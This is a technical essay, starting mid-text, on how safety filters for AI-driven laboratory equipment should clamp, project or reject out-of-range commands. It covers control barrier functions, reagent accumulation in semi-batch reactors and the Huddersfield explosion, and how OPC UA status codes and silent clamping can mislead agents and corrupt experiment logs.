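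If no movement is safe, *κ* is 0 and the old setpoint stays in effect, as it does after a rejection. The governor relies on that setpoint still being safe. According to the same paper, this assumption can fail when the software updates its model of the system during operation, because a setpoint that was safe under the old model may be unsafe under the new one.

### When there is no single nearest point

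A projection has exactly one answer if the permitted set is convex and includes its boundary. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. Ranges are convex, and so is any combination of ranges with linear joint limits like the one above. Markgraf and colleagues assume a convex set so that the same request always produces the same correction.

Projection onto a convex set is also non-expansive, meaning that two corrected commands are never further apart than the two requests were. UW-Madison's *Lecture 14 constrained optimization* (2024) covers the proof. A small rounding error in a request therefore cannot cause a large change in the command the instrument receives.

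When the permitted set has a gap, moving each request to the nearest permitted value can turn similar requests into very different commands, and a request can have two nearest values. Suppose a stirrer's shaft vibrates badly between 400 and 600 rpm, so the laboratory permits only speeds of at most 400 rpm or at least 600 rpm. A request for 499 rpm becomes 400 rpm and a request for 501 rpm becomes 600 rpm, so a 2 rpm difference in the request becomes a 200 rpm difference in the applied speed. At exactly 500 rpm, both limits are equally close, and the choice depends on a detail of the code, such as whether the programmer wrote "less than" or "less than or equal to".

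An agent that moves in small steps can also get stuck. If it starts at 400 rpm and asks for 50 rpm more, the filter returns it to 400 every time. *Safety of Dynamical Systems with Multiple Non-Convex Unsafe Sets* (2021) describes similar deadlocks in control systems, where the filter keeps the system safe but stops it from moving. Deadlocks are more likely around nonconvex obstacles, though a single convex obstacle can cause one too.

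The usual remedy is a smaller, convex set that fits inside the real one. For the stirrer, this means allowing only speeds up to 400 rpm, which makes the filter reliable but rules out every faster experiment. Researchers are working on filters that handle the gaps directly. *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets* (2026) uses the system's current state to choose a convex constraint at each step. Applied to the stirrer, such a rule would keep a shaft turning at 300 rpm below the gap, whether the request was for 499 or 501. In simulations with two obstacles, the paper's method averaged 1.9 milliseconds a step, compared with 92 for a more demanding method, and both kept the system safe. *Dynamically Feasible Planning and Control in Complex Environments* (2026) extends reference governors to permitted sets made of several convex pieces.

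Sometimes two limits conflict and no command satisfies both, so there is no nearest allowed point to project onto. A filter that projects must therefore also be able to reject commands.

### Safe-SDL's case for projection

*Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, makes the fullest argument for applying projection to an AI system's commands. Its method comes from control engineering, where filters correct the inputs to motors and heaters many times a second.

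The method uses a control barrier function, a number *h* that is calculated from the state of the equipment and shows how much safety margin is left. It is positive inside the safe region, zero on the boundary and negative outside. The filter lets the margin shrink, but more slowly as it gets smaller:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the boundary the margin may not shrink at all.

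For a reactor with an 80 °C ceiling, a simple choice is *h* = 80 − *T*. If α(*h*) = 0.1*h* per minute, the mixture may warm by up to 2 °C a minute at 60 °C, by 0.5 °C a minute at 75 °C, and not at all at 80 °C. Suppose that at 75 °C heat loss alone would cool the mixture by 1 °C a minute, and that each 100 W of heater power warms it by 1 °C a minute. The heater limit is then 150 W, so the filter reduces a 400 W command to 150 W.

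With several inputs and several limits, the filter solves a quadratic program. The model of the laboratory is d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *x* is the state, *f* describes how the state changes without any input, and *g* describes the effect of the input *u*. If *d* is the input that the AI system wants, the filter chooses the *u* that

minimises ‖*u* − *d*‖²

subject to ∇*h*ⱼ(*x*) · [*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*] + α(*h*ⱼ(*x*)) ≥ 0 for every limit *j*.

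The first line is the same squared distance as before. The second requires each margin's rate of change under the input *u* to satisfy the rule for d*h*/d*t*.

Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) show in *Control Barrier Functions* that, under some technical assumptions, a system that starts in the safe set stays there if its inputs always satisfy this condition. If noise or an error in the model pushes the system slightly outside, the same condition brings it back.

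The hard part is finding a suitable *h*. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, notes that no general recipe exists and that limits on the inputs complicate the design. For example, 80 − *T* is not a valid barrier function for the reactor if the reaction itself warms the mixture by 3 °C a minute at 75 °C. Switching the heater off would not be enough, because the filter would need 150 W of cooling, which a heater cannot supply. A valid function would have to restrict the concentration or start acting at a lower temperature.

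The tutorial also describes filters that leave the controller's commands unchanged until the system reaches the edge of the safe set, then switch to a prepared fallback, such as full cooling in a reactor. These filters interfere less often than those that look for the nearest input, but they can make the equipment jerk back and forth if the controller keeps pushing the system toward the edge.

### Does the smallest change preserve the experiment?

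*Safe-SDL* calls its rule the principle of minimal intervention. The filter changes the AI system's action only as far as safety requires, "preserving scientific intent while preventing hazardous outcomes". This is true for commands that are already safe, because the filter does not change them.

Suppose the agent running the flow reactor requested 140 °C and 2 mol/L because it was comparing temperatures at a fixed concentration. Projection in mol/L halves the concentration, so the run no longer belongs in the comparison. Projection in mmol/L lowers the temperature to 120 °C, so the run is still usable. If the agent was instead comparing concentrations at 140 °C, only the mol/L projection gives a usable run. Both corrections are minimal, and the filter cannot determine which one preserves the agent's intent because the request doesn't include the reason for the values. Either correction may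 also introduce new hazards.

The framework's quadratic program has no weights to set how much a change in one input counts relative to a change in another. Its example of a reactor's inputs includes heating, cooling and the rate of adding reagents, so the unweighted squared distance would combine watts with millilitres per minute.

The claim is much stronger for the kind of command that barrier functions were designed for. When a filter cuts heater power from 400 to 150 W for a second, the temperature controller keeps driving the reactor towards the same setpoint. If that setpoint is within the limits, the reactor reaches it a little later. Ames and colleagues minimise the change to the control input, which is only a means of reaching a goal. A setpoint chosen by an agent is usually part of the experiment's design, and nothing downstream will restore the missing 1 mol/L.

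### Which part would handle an agent's setpoint

Safe-SDL contains a second safeguard, a transaction protocol called CRUTD, which is based on how databases handle changes. The AI system requests target values for the settings. The software then reads the sensors and locks the equipment so that no other process can use it. It simulates the whole change on a digital twin (a computer model of the laboratory) and tests the simulated result against the limits. It carries out the command and confirms the result only if the test succeeds. If a check fails, the protocol aborts, restores the earlier state where appropriate, and logs what happened.

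A request for 140 °C and 2 mol/L specifies target values, so it would enter at the first step. The simulation would end at 180, above the limit of 160, so the test would fail and the protocol would abort before the quadratic program could correct anything. Barrier functions run at a lower level, next to the hardware, where they would correct inputs such as heater power during a command that had already passed the test.

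The paper leaves some doubt about this division. It illustrates the quadratic program as a filter on the AI system's commands, which could include setpoints. It also describes the hardware level as "refusing any action that would violate locally enforced safety constraints", although the barrier functions at that level change actions instead of refusing them. But it gives a good reason for using the protocol on an agent's commands. The guarantees from barrier functions assume continuous observation and control, whereas a planner sends separate instructions that each take time to carry out. A version for separate time steps exists, but Wang, Cohen and colleagues point out that its optimisation problem is generally nonconvex, so the difficulties with nearest points return.

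Safe-SDL's main example also ends in a rejection. An AI planner sends a command to add all of a catalyst at once, and the simulation predicts a temperature spike to 300 °C. The protocol rejects the command and prompts the planner to try a slower addition. The planner's next command, to add the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes, passes. The paper presents this as a documented case but leaves empirical deployment results to later versions, so the example is better read as an account of how the parts should work together.

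In that account, rejection preserved the scientific intent because the reaction still got its full dose of catalyst. Projection could have done the same if the command had set a pump rate and the program had kept pumping until the full volume had gone in. The filter would have slowed the pump, so the addition would only have taken longer. If the command had set a single volume, projection would have reduced it to the nearest permitted value, and the reaction would have run with too little catalyst.

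## How a corrected command can create conditions nobody chose

Too little catalyst is one example of a wider problem. When a filter changes one setting, the others keep the values that the agent chose to suit the original value. The instrument then runs a combination that neither the agent nor a chemist picked.

The case for clamping rests on three premises:

1. Every clamped value lies within the permitted range for its own setting.
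2. Settings that are each within range are safe together.
3. The nearest permitted value serves the purpose of the request.

The first premise follows from the clamping formula, so it fails only when the stored range is wrong for the run. *Bayesian optimization with known experimental and design constraints for chemistry applications* (Hickman, Aldeghi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. A reaction can't run above its solvent's boiling point, so a chemist might allow 10 to 100 °C for experiments in water but only 10 to 66 °C in tetrahydrofuran. Most optimisation software applies one range to every solvent. A filter that did the same would clamp a request for 120 °C to 100 °C, even in tetrahydrofuran. Storing a range for each solvent solves this, but the other two premises are harder to repair.

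### Two pumps and one reactor

The premise about purpose is easiest to test on equipment where no correction is dangerous. In an example with illustrative numbers, a 10 mL flow reactor has two pumps, one for reagent A and one for reagent B, with both reagents at the same concentration. Each pump can deliver up to 5 mL/min. The agent requests 4 mL/min of A and 8 mL/min of B.

Those two flows set the ratio of B to A, which is 8/4 = 2.0, and the residence time, which is how long the mixture spends in the reactor. The residence time is the volume divided by the total flow, which gives 10/12 of a minute, or 50 seconds.

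Clamping lowers B to 5 mL/min and leaves A unchanged, so the ratio falls to 1.25 and the residence time rises to 67 seconds. The filter could instead scale both flows down by the same factor, to 2.5 and 5 mL/min. That keeps the ratio at 2.0 but lengthens the residence time to 80 seconds. Running both pumps at full speed gives the shortest available residence time, 60 seconds, but lowers the ratio to 1.0.

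| | A and B (mL/min) | B:A | Residence time | Share of A converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 4 and 8 | 2.0 | 50 s | 39% |
| Clamped | 4 and 5 | 1.25 | 67 s | 40% |
| Both scaled down | 2.5 and 5 | 2.0 | 80 s | 53% |
| Both at full speed | 5 and 5 | 1.0 | 60 s | 33% |

The last column assumes feeds of 1 mol/L and a one-to-one reaction whose rate is proportional to both concentrations, with a rate constant of 1 L/(mol min). The clamped run gives almost the same conversion as the requested run because the longer residence time makes up for the shortage of B. A chemist who looked only at the conversion would not notice the problem and would attribute the 40% to the requested ratio and residence time, which the reactor never had.

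No permitted pair of flows keeps both the ratio and the residence time. A residence time of 50 seconds needs 12 mL/min in total, and the pumps can deliver only 10. Choosing which property to give up is a scientific decision. If the agent is studying the effect of the ratio, scaling both flows is the best correction, as long as the agent compares the result with other 80-second runs. If the product decomposes within about a minute, running both pumps at full speed may be better. Clamping changes the flows least, but that isn't a reason to prefer it for either purpose.

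In one of Hickman and colleagues' test cases, the ratio between two reagents' flows needed to be preserved. They used a model trained on data from a real flow reactor to simulate a reaction that attaches chemical groups to buckminsterfullerene, a 60-atom carbon molecule. The optimisers had to reach a yield of at least 90% and then minimise the cost of the reagents. In most cases they cut the flow of the expensive buckminsterfullerene and lowered the other reagent's flow with it, which kept the ratio near one and preserved the yield. Lowering only one flow would have changed the ratio, though an experiment with a different goal might not need to preserve it.

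Process engineers often set such priorities in advance. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) describes a control system for a polymerisation reactor. When cooling runs short, the system may lower the pressure setpoint, which slows the supply of monomer and so reduces the heat. It must still hold the temperature within 0.7 °C of the recipe, because temperature affects how the polymer chains grow. Someone who knew the product decided to let the pressure change in order to protect the temperature. A laboratory could similarly let an agent include a priority in its request, such as "keep the ratio".

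Another option is to let the agent request the quantities it is trying to control. The optimiser in *A framework for fully autonomous design of materials via multiobjective optimization* (2023) set reaction time directly, within limits of 60 and 300 seconds. If the two-pump driver accepted a ratio and a residence time, it could calculate that the shortest possible time at a ratio of 2.0 is 80 seconds, and clamp any shorter request to that. The ratio would stay unchanged because of how the programmer defined the settings, much as the result of a projection depends on the choice of units.

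### Reagent that builds up in a cool reactor

The team in that flow-chemistry project protected the reactor by giving each setting a lower and an upper bound, including 40 and 150 °C for temperature. This approach also relied on the reactor being safe at every combination of settings within those bounds.

Clamping each setting to its own limit can still produce a combination that isn't allowed. In the buckminsterfullerene reactor, each of the two pumps could run at up to 200 µL/min, but their total could not exceed 310, so running both at their maximum would break the limit by 90. *Molecular LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that the literature on self-driving laboratories treats safety as a property of interactions among software, hardware, materials, people and procedures. Dos Reis and Dravid list vacuum interlocks and models of beam damage among the protections that a microscope needs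 besides range checks.

Lowering the temperature can make a semi-batch reactor more dangerous. In this type of reactor, one reagent is in the vessel from the start and a pump adds the other slowly. Slow addition limits the heat, as long as the new reagent reacts soon after it arrives. If the mixture is too cool, the reagent accumulates and can release its heat later, all at once.

Suppose the agent requests 100 °C and a dose of 0.05 mol a minute for 30 minutes. The reactor is at 25 °C and has its usual ceiling of 80 °C. If *n* is the amount of unreacted reagent and *k* is the rate constant, then

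d*n*/d*t* = 0.05 − *kn*,

so after *t* minutes

*n* = (0.05/*k*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

In this illustrative reaction, the rate constant *k* is 0.5 per minute at 100 °C. The activation energy, which measures how strongly the rate depends on temperature, is 80 kJ/mol, so *k* falls to 0.116 per minute at 80 °C and 0.00076 per minute at 25 °C. Each mole releases 150 kJ as it reacts. The vessel holds 1 kg of liquid with a heat capacity of 2 kJ/(kg K), so each unreacted mole could warm the contents by 150/2 = 75 °C if the cooling failed.

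| Filter's response | Temperature during dosing | Unreacted after 30 minutes | Possible temperature rise | Highest temperature if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the request unchanged | 100 °C | 0.10 mol | 7.5 °C | 107.5 °C |
| Clamps the heater setpoint | 80 °C | 0.42 mol | 31 °C | 111 °C |
| Refuses only the heater command | 25 °C | 1.48 mol | 111 °C | 136 °C |
| Refuses both commands | no dosing | 0 | 0 | 25 °C |

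Clamping lowers the setpoint by 20 °C but quadruples the unreacted reagent, and the highest temperature after a cooling failure is 3.5 °C higher. While the cooling works, the clamped run is still cooler, so clamping does only modest harm in this example.

Refusing only the heater command is much worse. The filter blocks the request for 100 °C but passes the pump command, which is within range, so nearly all of the 1.5 mol of reagent ends up unreacted in a vessel at 25 °C. There may be no obvious problem at first. Then the agent reads the error, sees that the limit is 80 °C and sensibly sends a valid command for 80 °C. If all the reagent were still unreacted when the vessel reached that temperature, it would release heat at about 430 W, compared with 125 W during the planned dosing.

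Lowering the temperature can either reduce or raise the worst-case temperature, depending on how far it is lowered. With a ceiling of 90 °C, clamping would have reduced the worst case to about 105 °C. With a ceiling of 50 °C, it would have raised it to about 148 °C, which is worse than dosing at 25 °C. *Insights into maximum temperature of synthesis reactions in isothermal homogeneous semibatch reactors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports this kind of S-shaped curve for reactions that are slow or release a lot of heat. A filter that has only the allowed temperature range cannot determine where on the curve the clamped temperature falls.

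### Evidence from process safety

Chemical engineers have studied this mechanism for decades. *Thermally Safe Operation of a Cooled Semi-Batch Reactor* (Steensma and Westerterp, 1988) describes simulations of a slow reaction between two liquids in which only the coolant temperature varied. With coolant at about 40 °C, the mixture's temperature overshot modestly. At about 27 °C, reagent built up and then reacted suddenly, heating the mixture to about 122 °C above the coolant temperature. At 22 °C or below, the reaction never accelerated.

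Reagent builds up in bench-scale equipment too. In *Inherently Safer Processing*, Waldram and Singh measured the heat from reactions in a one-litre reactor. When they added acetic anhydride to methanol at 40 °C, more than 70% of the heat had yet to be released when dosing ended. A few drops of sulphuric acid sped up the reaction and cut that to about 30%. They also describe a sequence very similar to the refused heater command, in which dosing starts in a vessel that is far too cool, someone later warms it to the right temperature, and the accumulated reagent causes a runaway reaction. They add that good interlocks and training make this unlikely in a modern plant.

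Another reaction in the same study, by contrast, was so fast that its heat output was nearly the same at 75 and 90 °C, with almost no reagent left over at either temperature. Clamping its temperature from 90 to 75 °C would have been harmless. The danger of clamping therefore depends on the chemistry, which a temperature limit doesn't describe.

An explosion at a dye factory in Huddersfield, England, in 1996 shows how serious the problem can be. *Runaway Reaction During Production of an Azo Dye Intermediate* (Partington and Waldram, 2001) reconstructs the accident. The plant had made more than 100 batches a year for several years without an incident. Operators normally added nitrosyl sulphuric acid over five hours while keeping the mixture between 30 and 40 °C. On the day of the accident the mixture reached 50 °C, so they stopped the feed and cooled the mixture, but accidentally cooled it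 too far. They resumed the feed at 25 °C. The temperature dipped to 21 °C, then climbed past 60 °C, and the 2,270-litre vessel burst. Its lid landed about 150 metres away, but nobody was hurt.

In later laboratory tests, the share of heat released after the feed stopped was about 17% at 50 °C, 28% at 40 °C and 80% at 30 °C. The plant's instructions allowed 30 °C, so a setpoint within range could still leave most of the reagent unreacted when the feed stopped.

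Accumulation was probably only part of the cause. Partington and Waldram estimate that about 30% of the acid was unreacted, and they could not reproduce the runaway in simulations without another 34 kW of heat, perhaps from a steam valve left open. The same mistake would also be less likely to cause an explosion in a bench reactor, which loses heat much faster for its size than a 2,270-litre vessel. *Excess Cooling Can Cause a Runaway Reaction*, a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, concludes from the accident that the lower temperature limit is as critical for safety as the upper one.

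Overcooling is a rare cause of recorded accidents. Barton and Nolan, in *Incidents in the Chemical Industry Due to Thermal-Runaway Chemical Reactions*, reviewed 189 incidents in British batch reactors between 1962 and 1987. Of the 169 to which they could assign a main cause, only one came from running a reaction too cold, while 12 came from adding too much material and 8 from adding it too quickly. In six others, operators had left the stirrer off or started it late, so the reagents mixed and reacted all at once. Barton and Nolan warn that the counts have no statistical significance because many incidents go unreported.

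A filter could cause the same fault as in those six cases. If an agent requested a stirring speed above the limit and the filter rejected that command but let the pump run, reagent would build up in an unstirred vessel.

### All-or-nothing command groups

A filter can prevent these mismatches by treating related settings as an all-or-nothing command group. The agent submits the settings together, and the filter checks all of them before sending any. If any value fails the check, the filter sends none. In the dosing example, the pump never starts, and the agent can choose a new temperature and dosing rate while the vessel is still at 25 °C with no added reagent.

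Suppose both pumps in the two-pump reactor are running at 2 mL/min when the agent requests 4 mL/min from pump A and 8 from pump B, which has a limit of 5. A filter that checks each command separately accepts the first and refuses the second, so the ratio of B to A becomes 0.5 instead of the requested 2.0. Clamping B to 5 would have come closer, at 1.25. Refusing both commands avoids creating a new combination, because both pumps stay at 2 mL/min.

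The database-style transactions in *Safe-SDL* follow the same rule. But a pump can't take reagent back out of a mixture the way a database can undo a change to a record, so most of the protection has to come from checking the whole group first, including the path from the current state to the target.

Equipment can also reach its settings at different times even when the commands are accepted together. Suppose the agent submits a valid group of commands for 80 °C and the same dose. If the pump starts immediately while the reactor warms from 25 °C at 2 °C a minute, dosing is almost over by the time the vessel reaches 80 °C. About 0.7 mol is then unreacted, compared with 0.42 mol if the vessel had been at 80 °C throughout. The commands therefore also need an order, with heating first and the pump starting only when the measured temperature is high enough.

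An interlock on the pump can enforce that order even if the agent doesn't follow it. One manufacturing engineer, in Chemical Processing's *How Can We Better Control an Exotherm?*, recommends linking the feed to both a high and a low reactor temperature, so that monomer can't build up in a cold vessel. This interlock also protects against failures that no check on the original commands could catch, such as a heater that breaks halfway through dosing. When the Huddersfield company rebuilt its plant, it added computer control, hard-wired interlocks and a metering pump.

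The Lab Agent Protocol is all-or-nothing for a single task, but each Instrument Agent normally controls one instrument. If the heater and the pump are separate instruments, the heater's program rejects its task while the pump's program, which has no information about the heater, accepts its own. Zhu and colleagues recognise that steps can be safe individually but unsafe in combination, and they assign this check to a Lab Coordinator, a program with access to the whole workflow. The Lab Coordinator is optional for a single instrument but required where hazards cross between instruments. The protocol also allows a laboratory to put the heater and pump behind one Instrument Agent, so the AI agent could submit both settings as one task.

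Grouping too many settings together can block commands unnecessarily. If a group includes a camera's brightness, a harmless error in that setting would also block the heater command. Grouping a stop command with others can be dangerous. An agent that saw a reaction getting too hot might send "stop the pump" and "cool to −10 °C" together. If the reactor's lower limit is 5 °C, an all-or-nothing filter would refuse both commands and the pump would keep running. A command that only makes the equipment safer should never depend on another command being accepted.

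### When a rule is missing

Someone defending clamping could reply that the problem is an existing gap in the filter's rules. If 80 °C is dangerous at this dosing rate, a filter that allows the combination after clamping would also allow it if an agent requested it.

This is largely right about safety. Rejecting the request would not solve the problem, because an agent that learns of the 80 °C limit may well request 80 °C next and leave the dosing rate unchanged. The reactor would then carry out the same run as it would have with clamping, only later.

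The proper remedy is a rule about the combination. *Optimal control of batch processes via a deterministic Q-learning method* (2019) includes such a rule in a semi-batch reactor problem, as a limit on the temperature the mixture could reach if cooling failed. For the dosing example it would be

*T* + 75*n* ≤ *T*max.

With *T*max at 110 °C, a filter would block dosing at both 80 °C, where the reaction could reach 111 °C, and 25 °C, where it could reach 136 °C. This is harder to check than an ordinary joint limit because the filter has to calculate *n* from the planned dose, the temperature and the speed of the reaction instead of reading it from a setting. Similarly, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace-safety regulator, advises companies to define temperature, cooling conditions and addition time to keep a reaction within safe limits.

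Some laboratory systems already have rules about combinations. VERID, the agent system in *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), checks planned experiments against a chemical compatibility table and rejects mixtures that could react dangerously. If such rules were complete, a clamped command would be as safe as a requested one.

No laboratory can write a rule for every combination of settings, though, especially when its agents are exploring new reactions. Where no rule applies, the main protection is that somebody had a reason to choose the settings together. An agent might have taken 100 °C and 30 minutes from a published procedure, which is evidence that the two work as a pair. Clamping the temperature leaves the time at 30 minutes, even though that time was chosen for 100 °C.

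Rejecting the whole group at least gives the agent a chance to revise the addition time as well as the temperature. At 80 °C, adding the reagent over about 130 minutes instead of 30 would leave only 0.10 mol unreacted, the same as in the original plan. A careless agent would change only the temperature and resubmit, so the benefit depends on how well the agent understands the chemistry. But if a filter clamps the temperature and starts the pump, even an agent that understands the chemistry has no chance to revise the addition time first.

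Clamping also produces mismatches in a regular pattern. It changes every request above 80 °C to exactly 80 °C but leaves the accompanying settings, such as the dosing rate, suited to a hotter reactor. The further the request was above the limit, the worse the mismatch is likely to be. An agent that deliberately requests 80 °C can choose a dosing rate to match that temperature.

The objection about missing rules doesn't apply to the two-pump reactor. Flows of 4 and 5 mL/min are safe, and a complete set of safety rules should allow them, but the experiment is still wrong if the agent needed a flow ratio of 2.0.

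The objection holds if someone has reviewed the whole permitted region, including the combinations that clamping can produce. A chemist who has established that every temperature from 25 to 80 °C is safe at every permitted dosing rate has already approved the clamped run, even though nobody chose it for that experiment. Testing only the extremes would not be enough, because at the dosing rate in the example the most dangerous temperature is a little below 50 °C.

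## What the caller is told and what the record keeps

Clamping can mislead people even when every clamped setting is safe. Someone who believes a reactor ran at 120 °C when it ran at 80 °C will draw the wrong conclusion from the run. That risk depends on what the caller is told and what the laboratory records. A programmer can decide what to report and record separately from whether to reject or clamp, so there are four combinations.

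### Four combinations

The Lab Agent Protocol requires reported rejection, in which the caller gets an error. Some instruments instead reject commands silently. SMC's *Communication Manual* (2006) covers a line of temperature controllers that take setpoints from 10 to 60 °C. If a computer sends 95 °C in a correctly formed message, the controller discards the value but still returns ACK, the standard character for "acknowledged", which confirms only that the format was right. To discover the rejection, the program has to send a second command to read the setpoint back.

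Keysight, which makes electronic test equipment, provides an example of reported clamping. If a program asks for a signal pattern longer than the instrument allows, the instrument uses the longest one it can and reports "Pattern Length is set to limit: Entry was out of range", according to Keysight's *Message 11*. The message includes the name of the setting but not the value of the limit.

Beckhoff's *Limitation of the output value* describes silent clamping in a command that sends a value to a motor drive. An engineer can configure a minimum and a maximum for the value. If a program sends a value outside this range, the controller changes it to the limit and "no error message is output". The controller does issue a message if the engineer configures the limits wrongly, for example by setting the maximum below the minimum. Silent clamping may be acceptable on a machine that repeats one tested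 program, but an agent constantly sends new values.

Applied to the running example, a reactor at 25 °C with a ceiling of 80 °C and a request for 95 °C, the four combinations look like this:

| Combination | Reply to the caller | Setpoint afterwards | Real example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported rejection | Error | 25 °C | Lab Agent Protocol |
| Silent rejection | Success | 25 °C | SMC |
| Reported clamping | Notice of the change | 80 °C | Keysight |
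| Silent clamping | Success | 80 °C | Beckhoff |

A caller that receives plain "success" can't tell whether the setpoint is now 25, 80 or 95 °C.

A caller that receives an error still can't tell whether the setting changed. Keysight's instrument clamps the setting and then reports a programming error. The *Operating and Programming Guide* for an instrument that receives satellite signals lists the same error code, −222, for both clipped and ignored values. The instrument clips the value to the limit for most numeric commands, but ignores it for a few where clipping would make no sense, such as the command that selects which satellites to ignore. A program that treats every error as a refusal would be wrong about most of these commands.

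Keysight's *Warning Messages* describes warnings, including some for out-of-range index numbers, that appear on an instrument's screen but do not reach a program controlling it by cable. An agent running the instrument overnight would miss a warning that a person at the bench would see.

### How OPC UA codes the difference

OPC UA is a communication standard that connects industrial equipment from different manufacturers. A program called a server represents the equipment, and programs called clients read its values and write new ones. The server answers each write with a status code. In the OPC Foundation's *Common StatusCodes*, Good_Clamped means "The value written was accepted but was clamped", and Bad_OutOfRange means the value was out of range. If a client writes 95 °C where the maximum is 80 °C, the server can set 80 °C and return Good_Clamped, or refuse the write and return Bad_OutOfRange.

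The problem is that GoodClamped counts as a success. A status code is a 32-bit number whose top two bits give the severity: 00 for good, 01 for uncertain and 10 for bad. OPC Labs' *GoodClamped Field* lists the code as 0x00300000 in hexadecimal, so its top two bits are 00.

A client that checks only for failure will therefore miss the clamping. According to the *opcua::StatusCode Class Reference*, the C++ library open62541pp has a check that raises an exception only for a bad code, and its function for writing a value uses that check, so a program that relies on the exception continues after a clamped write. OPC Labs' *UAWriteResult Class Properties* documents a more helpful design, in which each write result has a separate property for clamping, but the programmer still has to remember to check it.

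The standard's own definitions seem to favor an uncertain code over Good_Clamped. Under the OPC Foundation's *StatusCode*, a server should use an uncertain code if it could not complete an operation in the manner the client requested but the operation did not fail entirely, which is a fair description of clamping. An uncertain code would also be easier to catch, because it would fail a check for good status. Good_Clamped passes that check and a check that the status is not bad, so a client has to compare the exact code to detect clamping.

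One reason not to give a clamped write a "bad" status is that clients must never use results with that status, yet the equipment now holds a valid new setpoint. This doesn't rule out an "uncertain" status.

Good_Clamped also doesn't include the applied value. To learn that 95 °C became 80 °C, the client has to read the setpoint afterwards. The server can flag that reading as being at its upper limit, but the same flag would apply if the agent had requested 80 °C.

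A question on the user forum of B&R, an automation manufacturer, shows how the code can fail to reach the person who needs it. In *How to Detect OPC UA Foundation success codes*, JackLin had set ranges for each user role, and the server clamped any value outside them. According to the help file, clamping would produce a Good_Clamped code. JackLin wanted to detect that code in the controller's program and show the user a pop-up explaining why the value had changed.

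Nobody in the discussion knew a direct way. One reply said the operator-display software might not have the information, because the OPC UA server did the clamping, and suggested checking for it in the application. Another suggested linking the input box to the server's range so that users could not enter a forbidden value. JackLin preferred this to the pop-up. The equivalent for an agent is a tool whose description includes the current limits. Scripts that bypass the tool would still need the code.

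A programmer who turns an OPC UA client into a tool for an agent should check specifically for the Good_Clamped status code, read the setpoint back, and include both the requested value and the actual setpoint in the reply. If the tool returns only "success", the agent isn't told about the clamping that the server reported.

### Why the published range doesn't predict the response

Part 8 of the standard defines a property called EURange, the range of values likely in normal operation. A client can read an item's EURange before writing to the item, but can't tell from it how the server will handle a value outside that range. The OPC Foundation's *AnalogItem VariableTypes* states, "The exact behaviour (accept, reject, clamp, etc.) in this case is Server-dependent."

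The word "accept" matters most for safety, because a server may publish a range of 5 to 80 °C and still apply 95 °C in full. The standard gives scaling a bar graph as an example use of EURange, so a laboratory shouldn't assume that anything enforces the range.

The rules for the write operation are consistent with this. Under the OPC Foundation's *StatusCodes* for that operation, a server must return Bad_OutOfRange for a value "outside the valid range", such as an option that isn't on a fixed list. But the server's programmer decides whether a temperature outside the normal operating range is invalid.

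The people who write the standard's compliance tests had trouble with this too. In *InstrumentRange requires additional clarification*, Allmendinger reported in December 2018 that one test expected Bad_OutOfRange for values outside a second range, InstrumentRange, which describes what the instrument can return. A manufacturer had complained, and the standard did not settle the question. Paul Hunkar, another participant, thought InstrumentRange was a hard limit and that servers should clamp or reject anything outside it. The group left the standard's text unchanged and decided against further tests of InstrumentRange. For EURange, it wanted tests that allowed all three responses.

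Gawthrop (2022) pointed out in *Warning on value outside EURange* that, three years later, some tests still produced a warning unless the server refused the value. The maintainers changed these tests to allow accepting and clamping too. The revised tests check whether a clamping server ends up with the right value, but the note on the change doesn't mention checking for the Good_Clamped code.

The same freedom extends to laboratory equipment through LADS, a companion standard that applies OPC UA to such devices. Its *AnalogControlFunctionType ObjectType Definition*, published by the OPC Foundation, defines a controller with a TargetValue for the setpoint and a CurrentValue for the measurement. Both use a data type from Part 8, so that data type's rule about values outside the range applies to them.

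Whoever configures the server may make the choice with a single digit. Beckhoff's *AnalogItemType* lists a WriteBehavior setting, where 0 accepts every value, 1 clamps and 2 rejects. Its example, a fill level in per cent, uses 1. The example also makes EURange (0 to 100) wider than the instrument's range (10 to 90), which reverses the standard's definitions. An engineer who copied it would have to test whether the server clamps a request for 95% to 90% or leaves it unchanged.

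### A plateau that doesn't exist

Silent clamping does its most lasting damage in the results table. Suppose the true yield of a reaction, in per cent, is

90 − 0.02(*T* − 85)²,

where *T* is the temperature in °C. These numbers are illustrative. The yield peaks at 90% at 85 °C and falls on both sides. The reactor's ceiling is 80 °C, the filter clamps silently, and the agent requests 60, 80, 100 and 120 °C. The program logs each requested temperature with the yield that follows.

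| Requested and logged | Applied | Yield in the log | True yield at the logged temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 60 °C | 77.5% | 77.5% |
| 80 °C | 80 °C | 89.5% | 89.5% |
| 100 °C | 80 °C | 89.5% | 85.5% |
| 120 °C | 80 °C | 89.5% | 65.5% |

Every yield in the log is correct, but two of the temperatures are wrong, so the log shows a plateau from 80 to 120 °C that doesn't exist. In a real laboratory, the last three yields would differ slightly because of experimental scatter, which would make the plateau look more convincing.

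If another laboratory repeated the last entry in a reactor that can reach 120 °C, it would get a yield of 65.5%, 24 percentage points lower than the log shows, and would probably look for the fault in its own equipment or reagents. A parabola fitted to the four logged points would peak at 102 °C with a predicted yield of 91.3%, but the true yield there is 84.2%. The log would also mislead an optimisation algorithm.

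The log could also mislead an engineer about whether it is safe to raise the ceiling. It appears to show a run in which the mixture reached 120 °C without trouble, but nobody has heated the mixture above 80 °C.

Someone who knew about the ceiling could repair this log by changing every temperature above 80 °C to 80 °C. That works only for a fixed range on a single setting. With rate limits, reference governors and projection, the applied value also depends on details such as the previous setpoint or the other settings. If the program didn't save those details, the applied values may be impossible to recover.

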